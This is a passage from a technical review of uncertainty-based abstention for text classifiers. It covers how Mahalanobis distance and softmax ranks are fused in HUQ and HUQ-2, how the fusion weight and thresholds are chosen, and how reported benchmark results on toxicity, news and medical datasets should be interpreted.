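2. The second check measures the Mahalanobis distance from the case's embedding to the nearest centre of the predicted class. Each class can have several centres, because suspected cases differ widely from one another. The case fails if its distance is above the 99th percentile for correctly classified validation cases of that class.

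A case goes to a physician if it fails either check, however well it does on the other. This includes both a confident prediction on a very unusual record and an ambiguous prediction on a typical one. A weighted rank sum could put both cases in the middle of the queue. The closest ranking rule is to sort by the larger of the two ranks, since a cutoff of 0.99 then refers every text that ranks above 0.99 on either signal.

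The distance also differs from HUQ's MD, which uses the nearest centre of any class. A record that the classifier labels "suspected" but lies among the unsuspected cases can have a low MD and still fail the veto.

The main drawback is that the system does not rank the cases it refers, so a physician with limited time cannot use it to decide which to review first. The hospital can change the workload only by changing the conformal probability or the distance percentile.

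The test set contained 1,373 patients from one Madrid hospital. The table gives results at the 95% setting. F2 measures accuracy on the cases decided automatically and weights missed suspected cases more heavily than false alarms.

| Checks used | Coverage | F2 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal only | 92.6% | 0.902 (0.875–0.926) |
| Distance only | 98.8% | 0.831 (0.785–0.872) |
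| Both | 91.3% | 0.913 (0.888–0.935) |

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that both checks are necessary, but the table supports this only weakly. With the veto added to the conformal check, the system referred about 18 more patients and F2 rose by 0.011, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The significant gain they report is over a third policy, a single threshold on predictive uncertainty, which had an F2 of 0.824. That policy decided 99.3% of cases automatically, so it kept many hard cases that the combined system referred.

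The veto may have had few truly unfamiliar records to refer, because the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. A threshold at the 99th percentile should refer about 1% of ordinary cases, and on its own it referred 1.2%.

Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised F2 to 0.945, but it reduced coverage to 84.7% and nearly doubled the share of suspected cases referred to a physician, from about 10% to 20%. The team presents the 99th percentile as the best setting on its own risk-weighted measure. The paper's main text describes the search for this setting as using validation data, but its appendix gives the comparison on the test set. If the test set influenced the choice, the reported results are slightly optimistic.

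## Choosing the fusion weight and the abstention threshold

The plain weighted sum (1−α)e + αa has no jumps or reversals, but it requires choosing α. In the 2023 HUQ experiments, this choice affected AUC-RC more than either region threshold did. A filter also needs a cut-off on the fused score, beyond which it abstains.

### The fusion weight as an exchange rate

α sets how much density rank a text must lose to cancel a gain in softmax rank. A gain of 0.01 in softmax rank is worth α/(1−α) times as much density rank, which is 0.01 at α = 0.5 and 0.09 at α = 0.9.

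Changing α reorders only pairs of texts on which the two signals disagree. If one text is higher on both ranks, its weighted sum is higher for any α between 0 and 1. Now suppose that one text is less familiar by a density-rank gap of dE, and the other is more ambiguous by a softmax-rank gap of dA. The less familiar text has the higher score when (1−α)dE > α·dA, so the pair flips at

α = dE / (dE + dA).

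Two ParaDetox sentences that Vazhentsev and colleagues use as examples show such a flip. "He was really scared" has a density rank of 0.62 and a softmax rank of 0.01. A sentence with a swear word has a density rank of 0.16 and a softmax rank of 0.90. The gaps are dE = 0.46 in density rank and dA = 0.89 in softmax rank, so the order flips when the weight on the softmax rank is 0.46/1.35, or about 0.34.

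| α | "He was really scared" | Sentence with a swear word | Reviewed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.437 | 0.382 | "He was really scared" |
| 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.456 | sentence with a swear word |

(The paper's HUQ values for these sentences, 0.25 and 0.45, are the positions of the fused scores within the test set, so they differ from the sums.)

The classifier labelled both sentences correctly, so swapping them leaves AUC-RC unchanged. α matters only when one prediction in a pair is wrong, the other is right, and the two signals rank them in opposite orders. If the two ranks were independent, the signals would order half of all pairs differently, and raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 would reverse the combined order of about 13% of those.

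In HUQ, the flip formula applies to pairs outside the in-distribution region. In HUQ-2, a pair still flips at most once as α rises, but it can flip even when both signals rank the two texts in the same order. With c = 2, a text with e = 1 and a = 0.5 scores below a text with e = 0.95 and a = 0 until α reaches 0.55.

### Ordering by probability of error

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates a rule that dates to Chow's 1970 work. For a fixed classifier, the best policy abstains when the expected loss of a prediction exceeds a threshold. If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is the probability that the predicted label is wrong, so the best abstention score ranks texts by that probability.

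The same order gives the lowest expected AUC-RC, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove. A mistake at position j in the queue counts towards the selective risk at every later position too, so it adds

wⱼ = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n

to the sum of selective risks. These weights fall from the front of the queue to the back, so the expected sum is smallest when the texts most likely to be wrong come last. The metric that Traub and colleagues propose also has weights that fall along the queue, so it has the same ideal order. If no α reaches that order, however, the two metrics can favour different values of α.

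Paplhám and colleagues split the probability of error into a true aleatoric part, which even the best possible classifier would have, and a true epistemic part, which is this classifier's excess over that minimum. Selective classification weights the two parts equally. If an operator also limits the average excess error among accepted predictions, the epistemic part may need more weight than the aleatoric part, but never less.

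This result does not imply α = 0.5, because the theorem adds probabilities of error and HUQ adds ranks. Suppose the aleatoric part of the error is 0.5 times the softmax rank a, and the epistemic part is 0.05 times the density rank e. Their sum, 0.05e + 0.5a, puts texts in the same order as (1 − α)e + αa with α = 0.91. A high α can therefore mean that unfamiliarity adds little to the error rate on the dataset.

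The validation set used to choose α should contain the classifier's real mistakes. Testing how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar texts is not a substitute. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common an input is in each source, not on whether the classifier gets it right, so an α tuned for detection could be too low for abstention.

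### When a weighted sum can match that order

Let η(e, a) be the error rate among texts with density rank e and softmax rank a. A weighted sum of the two ranks orders texts by error rate only if η is an increasing function of (1−α)e + αa for some fixed α. This means the lines of equal error on a plot of e against a must be straight and parallel.

Heng and Soh show that if, for every text, a classifier's highest probability equals its true chance of being correct, that probability is an optimal score by itself, so α = 1 and the density rank adds nothing. This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires only that confidence and accuracy agree on average. The density rank is useful to the extent that familiar and unfamiliar texts with the same SR have different error rates.

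A weighted sum fails when a high rank on either signal alone makes a mistake likely. Suppose the error rate is 30% for texts with at least one rank above 0.9 and 2% for all others. An unfamiliar text (Mahalanobis rank 0.95, softmax rank 0.05) and an ambiguous text (Mahalanobis rank 0.05, softmax rank 0.95) should then both come ahead of a text with 0.6 on both. If α is the weight on the softmax rank, the weighted sum puts the unfamiliar text ahead only when α is below 0.39, and the ambiguous text only when α is above 0.61. No α puts both ahead, but taking the larger of the two ranks does.

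A team can look for this pattern by dividing its validation texts into a three-by-three grid by low, middle and high rank on each score, then comparing the error rates in the nine cells. The comparison needs a few hundred misclassified texts, because with only 44 the average cell would have about five.

### Fitting an error predictor instead

Another option is to fit a logistic regression that predicts mistakes from the two ranks:

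log-odds of a mistake = b₀ + b_E·e + b_A·a.

If both coefficients are positive, this gives the same order as the weighted sum with α = b_A/(b_E + b_A), so b_E = 1 and b_A = 3 correspond to α = 0.75. The regression can therefore produce the same orders as a search over α, but it maximises the likelihood of the observed mistakes instead of minimising AUC-RC. It also outputs a probability of error, and with extra terms such as e·a it can fit curved lines of equal error.

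A more flexible predictor needs more labelled mistakes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* covers the general case of learning an uncertainty score for a fixed classifier, for instance by using regression to predict its losses. The method is guaranteed to rank inputs correctly if the data distribution is known, the chosen family of functions contains a correct score, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum. With only a few dozen mistakes, the distribution is far from known.

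Fitted combinations can also do worse than their best input. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 held-out images, 76 of them misclassified. AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.9230 for the softmax score alone and 0.8224 for a feature distance alone. A regression on the highest probability, entropy and the distance reached 0.8814, and dropping the distance raised this to 0.9235.

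Gogulapati suggests that the difference between maximising likelihood and ranking well may matter here. A direct search over α that included α = 1 would have at least matched the softmax score on the data used for the search. The experiment is limited evidence against rank fusion, because it covers one training run, uses raw scores instead of ranks, and replaces MD with a simpler distance that ignores correlations between features.

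*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model answering multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 77.2% of questions with a trained combination of several uncertainty scores, compared with 84.9% with a single probability-based score. The combination did not reduce violations of the error limit enough to justify answering fewer questions.

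### HUQ's grid search

To choose α, Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside 20% of the training set for validation, tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept the settings with the lowest AUC-RC. With five candidates for δmin and three for δmax, the printed grid has 165 combinations.

The team fine-tuned its final classifiers on the full training set, but it is unclear from the description whether the classifiers used in the search were fine-tuned without the validation texts. Anyone repeating the search should keep those texts out of fine-tuning, or both the scores and the number of mistakes will be too low.

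The table lists the α selected in each set of the paper's plots for ELECTRA with MD. It also gives the ratio of MD's AUC-RC to SR's, averaged over five runs, and a rough estimate of the number of validation mistakes, based on the dataset size, the sampling rate and the classifier's accuracy.

| Dataset | MD's AUC-RC ÷ SR's | α, plots varying α | α, plots varying δmin | α, plots varying δmax | Validation mistakes |
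|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 105 |
| ToxiGen | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 260 |
| 20 News Groups | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 230 |
| ImplicitHate | 1.02 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 130 |
| Twitter | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 120 |
| SST-5 | 1.03 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 710 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.33 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,100 |

The selected α mostly follows the relative quality of the two signals. In the plots varying α, the selected value is 0.5 or lower on the three datasets where MD beats SR, and 0.5 or higher on the other five. But the better signal never gets all the weight in these plots. Even on ParaDetox, where MD is far better, the softmax rank gets 0.4.

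On ParaDetox, SST-5 and the Amazon reviews, δmin was 0 in these plots, so the curve of AUC-RC against α runs from MD's value at α = 0 to SR's at α = 1. These two values are far apart on ParaDetox and the Amazon reviews, where a badly chosen α makes AUC-RC much worse. On ImplicitHate, the curve is fairly flat, so most choices of α give similar results.

The paper highlights ToxiGen, where the selected α of 0.5 was very close to the best value on the test set. HUQ's AUC-RC was 10.6% lower than MD's and 9.6% lower than SR's. At α = 1, HUQ still outperformed SR because it treats texts in the in-distribution region differently. These results come from a favourable run. Averaged over five runs, HUQ's advantage was 10.3% over SR but only 3.8% over MD.

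### How stable the selected weight is

The selected α differs between plots on five of the eight datasets. On ImplicitHate it is 0.7 in two sets of plots and 1.0 in the third, which gives the density rank no weight outside the in-distribution region. Some of this variation may be real, because each trained model produces different embeddings and makes different mistakes.

The agreement on the other three datasets is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because on ParaDetox and the Amazon reviews, the plots that vary α and those that vary δmin list identical settings and so may show the same trained model.

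In HUQ's own results, the search sometimes chose poor settings. The grid includes α = 0 and α = 1 with δmin at 0, which reproduce the MD and SR rankings almost exactly, so the best settings would never do noticeably worse than either score alone. But with ELECTRA and MD, HUQ did slightly worse than SR. Its average AUC-RC was 1.5% higher on ImplicitHate and 0.6% higher on the Amazon reviews.

### Why few mistakes make the choice noisy

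The number of classifier mistakes limits the search more than the number of validation texts does. ParaDetox has about 39,500 texts, and the team sampled 20% of them for training. A fifth of that sample, about 1,580 texts, is used for validation. At 97.2% accuracy, the classifier gets about 44 of these wrong, and the search scores all 165 combinations by where they rank those 44 texts.

AUC-RC also weights mistakes very unequally. In a long queue, the weight wⱼ is close to ln(n/j). A mistake 1% of the way into the queue, among the predictions the score rates most certain, has a weight of about 4.6, while a mistake 90% of the way in has a weight of about 0.105. One confident mistake therefore counts as much as 44 mistakes near the back, which is the total number of mistakes in the ParaDetox validation set. One mislabeled text near the front could determine α for the whole filter.

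Smaller datasets make the problem worse. In their medical paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues list the need for labelled validation data as a limitation of hybrid methods. On the 190 picture descriptions with anxiety labels, HUQ with MD had a normalised AUC-RC of −0.17, compared with 0.11 for MD alone. On 202 letters, HUQ with MD scored 0.01 and MD alone scored 0.11. The standard deviations over five runs are between 0.10 and 0.23, so neither gap is conclusive, but tuning did not produce a reliable improvement.

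Scoring the training texts out of fold gives the search more mistakes to use. The team splits the training set into, say, five parts and fine-tunes five classifiers, each on four parts, so that every classifier scores the part it has not seen. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues use out-of-fold predictions to set referral thresholds, because thresholds fitted on records seen in training would look better than they are. On ParaDetox, out-of-fold scoring would raise the number of mistakes available to the search from about 44 to about 220, but it would require five rounds of fine-tuning. The team needs to rank the scores separately within each part, because MD and SR can have different scales in different classifiers.

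### A bootstrap check and a default

A bootstrap shows whether the validation set contains enough information to choose α. It needs no further training:

1. Store the two ranks of each validation text and whether the classifier got it wrong.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from these texts, with replacement.
3. Compute AUC-RC on the sample for each α from 0 to 1, and record the α with the lowest value.
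4. On the same sample, record how much lower AUC-RC is at the α originally selected than at α = 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times.

The data support an α between 0.6 and 0.8 if the best α falls in that range in nearly all samples, but not if it varies from 0.1 to 0.9. The differences from step 4 matter more, because a widely varying α does little harm when the curve is flat. If those differences fall on both sides of zero, the validation results don't justify moving away from equal weights.

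The bootstrap should resample independent units. Hospital records from the same patient tend to be similar, and the mortality dataset in the medical paper has about seven records per patient, so a team using it should resample patients rather than individual records. The bootstrap also keeps the classifier fixed, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs.

When validation data are scarce, α = 0.5 is a reasonable default. It is the median of the eight values selected in the plots varying α, and half of those values lie within 0.1 of it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* also uses equal weights.

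Equal weights can be a poor choice, as on the Amazon reviews, where validation selected a weight of 0.9. A team with a few dozen labelled mistakes can still guard against this by comparing three options: SR alone, MD alone and the equal-weight sum. It should give up equal weights only if another option is clearly better. Comparing three candidates instead of 165 makes it much less likely that the team will pick one that did best by chance.

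### Setting the abstention threshold

Once α is chosen, a team with a fixed review budget can set the threshold without labels. Suppose a site receives 20,000 comments a day and its moderators can read 1,000. The filter should refer 5% of comments to them, so the threshold is the 95th percentile of the fused scores on recent comments.

The fused score at that percentile is usually below 0.95, because few texts rank near the top on both signals. If the ranks were independent and α were 0.5, the 95th percentile would be a fused score of 0.84. In that case, a threshold of 0.95 would refer only about 100 comments a day and leave 90% of the moderators' time unused. At α = 0.9 the right threshold would be 0.905, so the team has to recalculate it whenever α changes.

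The team should set the threshold on a large sample of recent comments. With 1,000 comments, the standard error of the referred share is about 0.7 percentage points, or 140 comments a day. With 10,000, it is about 44 comments a day, and the extra comments are easy to add because they need no labels. The team should also refresh the sample regularly, since a threshold or α fitted before the traffic changed may no longer suit it.

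A small review budget is also a reason not to choose α by the full AUC-RC, which depends heavily on confident mistakes that the moderators will never see. A team that reviews 5% of its traffic cares most about how many mistakes fall in that 5%. That count is noisy at a single cut-off, so a sensible compromise is to average the selective risk over coverages from about 90% to 99%.

### Checking the error rate at the threshold

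A review budget does not limit the error rate among the published predictions. To estimate that rate, the team needs labelled texts that it did not use for fine-tuning or for choosing α. Suppose the filter keeps 950 of 1,000 such texts and the classifier mislabels 20 of those it keeps. The observed selective risk is 2.1%, and the Clopper-Pearson method, which computes exact limits for a proportion, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.0%.

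This bound is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance. If the team compares many thresholds and picks one that meets its target, some will pass by luck, so the bound needs a correction. Gogulapati compared five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration set sizes, and divided the permitted 5% chance of failure by 315, the total number of combinations. With that correction, the upper bound in the example rises from 3.0% to about 4.3%.

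The correction makes certification harder when labels are scarce. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 accepted texts with no mistakes for a single threshold chosen in advance, and 171 for 315 combinations. With 250 calibration images, Gogulapati could not certify the 5% target for either the distance or its combination with the softmax scores. With 1,000, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images with an observed error rate of 2.1%, and the combination accepted 80.6% with an observed error rate of 2.2%. The combination accepted fewer because it ordered the images less well.

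A team that can hire more moderators can instead use Chow's rule to set the threshold from costs. If a moderator always gives the right label, review is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $10, this ratio is 5%. The fused score is not a probability, so the team has to measure the error rate among labelled texts with scores just below its current threshold. If 12% of those predictions are wrong, each extra review costs $0.50 and prevents an expected $1.20 in mistakes, so the review budget is too small.

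## Testing the fused score against its two parts

A fused score takes more work than SR alone because it needs stored embeddings, a covariance matrix, a reference set and a tuned α. This work is worthwhile only if the fused score orders mistakes better than either of its parts does alone. On the Amazon reviews with ELECTRA, HUQ with MD had an AUC-RC (lower is better) 24% lower than that of MD but 0.6% higher than that of SR, so a team already using SR would have gained nothing by switching.

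This standard is slightly harsh, because it compares the fused score with whichever part did better on the test data. A team would have to choose between SR and MD on validation data, and would sometimes choose wrongly. But wrong choices are most likely when SR and MD perform similarly, and then they make little difference. The comparison is therefore close to a team's actual choice between fusing the scores and using just one.

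Training also introduces randomness. Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed gives a classifier that makes different mistakes, so a test needs several seeds to show whether a gain would recur.

### Eight datasets and two models

For the 2023 benchmark, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA and BERT, with 110 million parameters each. Five of the eight datasets concern toxicity or hate speech, and the other three are 20 News Groups, SST-5 and the Amazon reviews. To save computing time, the team used only 10% of the training texts from Amazon, ImplicitHate and Jigsaw, and 20% of those from ParaDetox.

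The table gives ELECTRA's AUC-RC (lower is better) and its spread over the five seeds. The last two columns compare HUQ with the better of SR and MD on each dataset.

| Dataset | SR | MD | HUQ with MD | Change from better part, ELECTRA | Change from better part, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 ± 5.0 | 11.8 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 2.3 | −4.7% | −6.5% |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 ± 6.1 | 66.2 ± 7.0 | 63.7 ± 5.5 | −3.8% | −0.2% |
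| Jigsaw | 112 ± 17 | 101 ± 19 | 95 ± 11 | −5.9% | −3.2% |
| Twitter | 887 ± 17 | 913 ± 28 | 878 ± 16 | −1.0% | −0.05% |
| ImplicitHate | 380 ± 20 | 386 ± 53 | 386 ± 31 | +1.5% | −2.4% |
| 20 News Groups | 433 ± 33 | 436 ± 32 | 383 ± 34 | −11.6% | −6.3% |
| SST-5 | 446 ± 5 | 459 ± 12 | 434 ± 5 | −2.8% | +0.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 | +0.6% | +0.02% |

With each model, HUQ beat both of its parts on six of the eight datasets, though not the same six. The median change across all 16 comparisons was a drop of about 2.6%.

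Fusion worked best on 20 News Groups, where SR and MD were almost equally good and the fused score was far better than either. That can happen only if the two scores misrank different classifier mistakes, so that each corrects some of the other's errors. Fusion did not help on ImplicitHate with ELECTRA, even though SR and MD were also close there.

The 2023 paper reports a gain of 13.0% on 20 News Groups because it divides the 50-point drop by HUQ's own score. Dividing by the SR baseline's score gives 11.6%. The paper's other large percentages are calculated the same way, so they are also slightly too high.

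This gain is easier to judge on the normalised scale. The test set has about 7,500 texts, and ELECTRA appears to mislabel about 16% of them, judging by the number of mistakes that remain at 95% coverage. With those figures, a rough conversion gives scores of about 0.70 for SR and about 0.75 for HUQ.

HUQ is more impressive as protection against choosing the wrong score. SR is far worse than MD on ParaDetox, and MD is far worse than SR on the Amazon reviews, but HUQ's AUC-RC was never more than 1.5% above that of the better score. But a team would also see gaps that large in validation data, so it could get most of this protection by testing both scores and keeping the better one.

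### Gains compared with the spread between seeds

Only two of the 12 gains are larger than the spread of either score, and both are with ELECTRA. On 20 News Groups, the gain is 50 points, with spreads of 33 and 34. On SST-5, it is 12 points, with spreads of 5. On ParaDetox, by contrast, the gain is 0.55, with spreads of 1.8 and 2.3.

An average over five runs varies less than a single run, so the gap between two averages should be compared with its standard error. If the spreads are standard deviations and the two sets of runs are independent, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors on 20 News Groups and 4.2 on SST-5. With BERT, it is 1.7 on 20 News Groups. The other nine gains are smaller than one standard error.

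This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the runs are related. Unnormalised AUC-RC also reflects the classifier's accuracy, a problem that *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on detecting image classifiers' confident mistakes, also raises. An unusually accurate seed therefore lowers the scores of SR, MD and HUQ together. Suppose SR scores 400, 430 and 460 with three seeds, and the fused score is 390, 420 and 450. Each has a standard deviation of 30, three times the gain of 10, yet the fused score is better by exactly 10 with every seed.

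The right test is to subtract one score from the other within each seed and measure the spread of the differences. The paper's tables give the spread of each score separately, so we can't tell from them which of the small gains are consistent. Anyone repeating the experiment should save the results for each seed.

The number of wins is another rough check. If HUQ were no better than the better of its two parts and each comparison were an independent coin toss, it would win at least 12 of 16 about 4% of the time. But both models are tested on the same eight datasets, so the comparisons aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than this. HUQ with MD probably does have a small average advantage, but Vazhentsev and colleagues go too far in calling the improvements significant on six of eight datasets for both models, since one of those improvements is the 0.05% on Twitter.

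### Why RDE left less to gain

The choice of density score matters as much as the fusion. With DDU in place of MD, HUQ beat both of its component scores on all eight datasets with ELECTRA and on five with BERT. With RDE, it beat both on four datasets with ELECTRA and on six with BERT.

RDE is hard to improve on partly because it already finds mistakes in toxicity data well. With ELECTRA, RDE alone had an AUC-RC of 9.0 on ParaDetox, 63.2 on ToxiGen and 93.1 on Jigsaw. All three are lower than for HUQ with MD, so on these datasets replacing MD with RDE helped more than fusing MD with SR. Adding SR to RDE changed the figures only slightly, to 8.9, 63.4 and 91.8.

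Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to RDE's separate covariance matrix for each class, which makes it suited to identifying decision boundaries as well as unfamiliar texts. If the density score already flags many texts near a boundary, SR has less to add. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DDU also gives each class its own covariance matrix, yet fusion improved on DDU on all eight datasets with ELECTRA. RDE's kernel PCA and its protection against outliers may matter too, but the experiments do not test them separately.

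RDE also does much worse than SR in some cases. With ELECTRA, its AUC-RC was 20% above SR's on Twitter and 63% above it on the Amazon reviews. Fusion removed most of this gap, leaving HUQ 2% above SR on Twitter and 0.1% above it on Amazon. Fusing RDE with SR also produced the largest gain in the benchmark, on 20 News Groups with ELECTRA. AUC-RC there was 432 for RDE and 433 for SR, and fusion lowered it by 15% to 366.

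### What the fused score costs to run

Vazhentsev and colleagues report that ranking and combining the scores for HUQ adds 0.02% to MD's running time. MD is only a few percent slower than SR on most datasets.

The team also tested two methods that need more computation, a deep ensemble and SelectiveNet. A deep ensemble trains several classifiers separately and combines their predictions. With five classifiers, it took 389 seconds to score the Amazon test set, compared with 82 for HUQ. HUQ beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5, while on ImplicitHate and the Amazon reviews only the ensemble clearly outperformed SR. SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output trained to determine when to abstain. It needs a separate model for each level of coverage, and it never beat SR on the three datasets tested.

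Khallaf and Sharoff measured a much larger relative slowdown in their multilingual experiments. SR took about 1.60 seconds per test fold, while MD and HUQ each took 5.78 seconds, or 3.6 times as long. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, took 21.12 seconds for 20 runs.

The timings may not cover the same steps for every method. Two other scores that work on embeddings took about 1.35 seconds, less than SR, even though extracting an embedding requires running almost the whole network. If the code saves the embedding during the ordinary prediction, MD needs no second pass, and the overhead should be closer to the 2023 figures. A team can measure the overhead by timing its own implementation, but even by the higher estimate, the fused score takes far less time than 20 passes.

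### Hospital records

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ and HUQ-2 on eight medical datasets in 2025. Three are large:

- **Mortality:** GatorTron, a transformer for clinical text, predicts whether a patient dies. The data come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, and contain 260,195 records.
- **Outpatient visits:** Longformer, a transformer for long documents, picks one of 363 diagnoses. The dataset is private and contains nine million records.
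- **Diagnosis codes:** Clinical-Longformer assigns several of the 50 most common diagnosis codes to each of 115,250 records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the public collection.

The table gives normalised results over the first 50% of rejections, so higher is better. For diagnosis codes, where a prediction can be partly right, the metric uses the F1 score of the retained records instead of the error rate.

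| Score | Mortality | Outpatient visits | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| MD | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| HUQ with MD | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| HUQ-2 with MD | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| RDE | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| HUQ with RDE | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| HUQ-2 with RDE | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Best Monte Carlo dropout score | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

The standard deviations over five seeds are at most 0.02 for mortality and diagnosis codes, except for HUQ-2 with RDE on diagnosis codes, where it is 0.05. The team trained only one model on the outpatient dataset because of its size, so those results have no standard deviation.

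The Mortality results give the strongest evidence for fusion in either study. SR and MD did about equally well, and HUQ beat the better of the two by 0.07, several times the spread. Over the full curve, HUQ with MD scored 0.67 and SR scored 0.55. That gain is more than twice the rough estimate for 20 News Groups. RDE alone again did as well as the fused scores that used it.

Monte Carlo dropout did even better over the first half of the rejections, but it needed 20 times as many passes. Over the full curve, HUQ-2 with MD did better, scoring 0.69 to dropout's 0.67. The first half is closer to how a hospital would use the system, so dropout is the better choice here if the hospital can run the extra passes. It is a risky default, though, because it did worse on the diagnosis codes than rejecting records at random.

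The outpatient results show that a weak part can still improve the fused score. MD ordered these records slightly worse than chance, and fusing it with SR gave the same result as SR alone. RDE was also much weaker than SR, but HUQ with RDE beat SR by 0.07, so RDE must have caught some mistakes that SR missed. Rejecting 40% of the records by this fused score raised the classifier's accuracy by 15%.

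That advantage depends on how many records the system can reject. HUQ with RDE performed about as well as dropout until the system had rejected about 30% of the records, and better after that. A clinic that can review 5% of its records would see little difference between the two. In Khallaf and Sharoff's tests on familiar kinds of text, no score was clearly best at rejection rates from 1% to 15%.

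The percentages in the medical paper are mostly differences between normalised scores. For example, the reported 8% advantage of HUQ-2 over MD on diagnosis codes is the difference between scores of 0.34 and 0.26. These percentages can't be compared directly with those in the 2023 benchmark, which are relative changes in AUC-RC.

### When one part is worse than random

The results on the five mental-health datasets are much less favourable. The team used RuBioRoBERTa, a Russian biomedical transformer, to detect depression or anxiety from short texts.

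| Dataset | Records | SR | MD | HUQ with MD | HUQ-2 with MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, essays | 557 | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |
| Anxiety, comments on COVID | 413 | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.11 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.22 |
| Depression, social media | 224 | 0.01 ± 0.19 | 0.03 ± 0.10 | −0.04 ± 0.22 | −0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Anxiety, letters | 202 | 0.02 ± 0.11 | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.04 ± 0.17 |
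| Anxiety, picture descriptions | 190 | −0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | −0.17 ± 0.23 | −0.16 ± 0.28 |

HUQ and HUQ-2 with MD both performed worse than the better of their two parts on all five datasets. Most of the gaps are small relative to the spread, but they all go in the same direction, so fusion may hurt performance on small datasets.

On the picture descriptions, SR made the mixture worse. Since α cannot be negative, a weighted sum can do no better with a worse-than-random signal than give it zero weight. The search would have had to find that weight from a small share of 190 records. It had far more data on the outpatient visits, where it did prevent MD from making the mixture worse.

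The classifiers were also weak. Apart from the one for depression essays, their reported validation scores were only 0.56 to 0.61 on two-class tasks. A classifier that has barely learned its task provides little useful information for either Mahalanobis distance or softmax uncertainty.

The spread over seeds also understates the uncertainty, because retraining the model does not change which texts are in the test set. Suppose the test set were a fifth of the picture descriptions (38 texts) and the classifier mislabelled 16 of them. Random orderings would then average 0 on the normalised scale with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so SR's −0.29 is less surprising than it looks. The dataset illustrates a real danger of fusion but does not show how common it is.

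### Does HUQ-2 improve on HUQ?

The medical study compares HUQ-2 with HUQ on eight datasets, using MD, DDU or RDE as the density score. Over the first half of the rejections, HUQ-2 scored higher than HUQ in 13 of the 24 comparisons, lower in nine and the same in two.

The evidence for HUQ-2 comes from mortality and diagnosis codes, where it beat HUQ by 0.02 to 0.04 with MD or DDU. The standard deviations are about 0.01, so these differences are probably real, though small. With RDE, HUQ-2 matched HUQ on mortality and scored slightly lower on the codes. On the outpatient visits, the only large dataset from outside MIMIC, HUQ-2 never beat HUQ. With RDE it scored 0.44 to HUQ's 0.47, and over the full curve it scored 0.50 to HUQ's 0.56.

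The results on the mental-health datasets are inconclusive. With all three density scores, HUQ-2 was higher on social-media posts, by 0.01 to 0.11, and lower on the COVID comments, by 0.06 to 0.09. These datasets have 224 and 413 records, and most of the standard deviations are larger than the differences.

HUQ-2 may help somewhat on hospital records, but these results do not support replacing HUQ with it everywhere. The medical tables also omit the plain weighted sum of ranks, so they don't show whether the extra steps in either method improve on it. A team would do well to include the plain sum in its own comparison, given the reversals that HUQ-2's formula allows.

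### Classifiers built from large language models

All the classifiers in both benchmarks are encoders, which read a whole text and output class probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues list the lack of large language models as a limitation of the medical study. Khallaf and Sharoff left them out because earlier work had found they do not consistently beat BERT-sized models at text classification. Searches of arXiv found no test from 2025 or 2026 of rank fusion on a classifier built from a large language model.

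The nearest evidence comes from generated answers and is discouraging for the density score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation was in seven. The paper suggests that a false answer need not look unusual in the embedding, because the model generated it in the same way as its true answers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that density scores performed well in selective text classification but did much worse than trivial baselines in selective generation.

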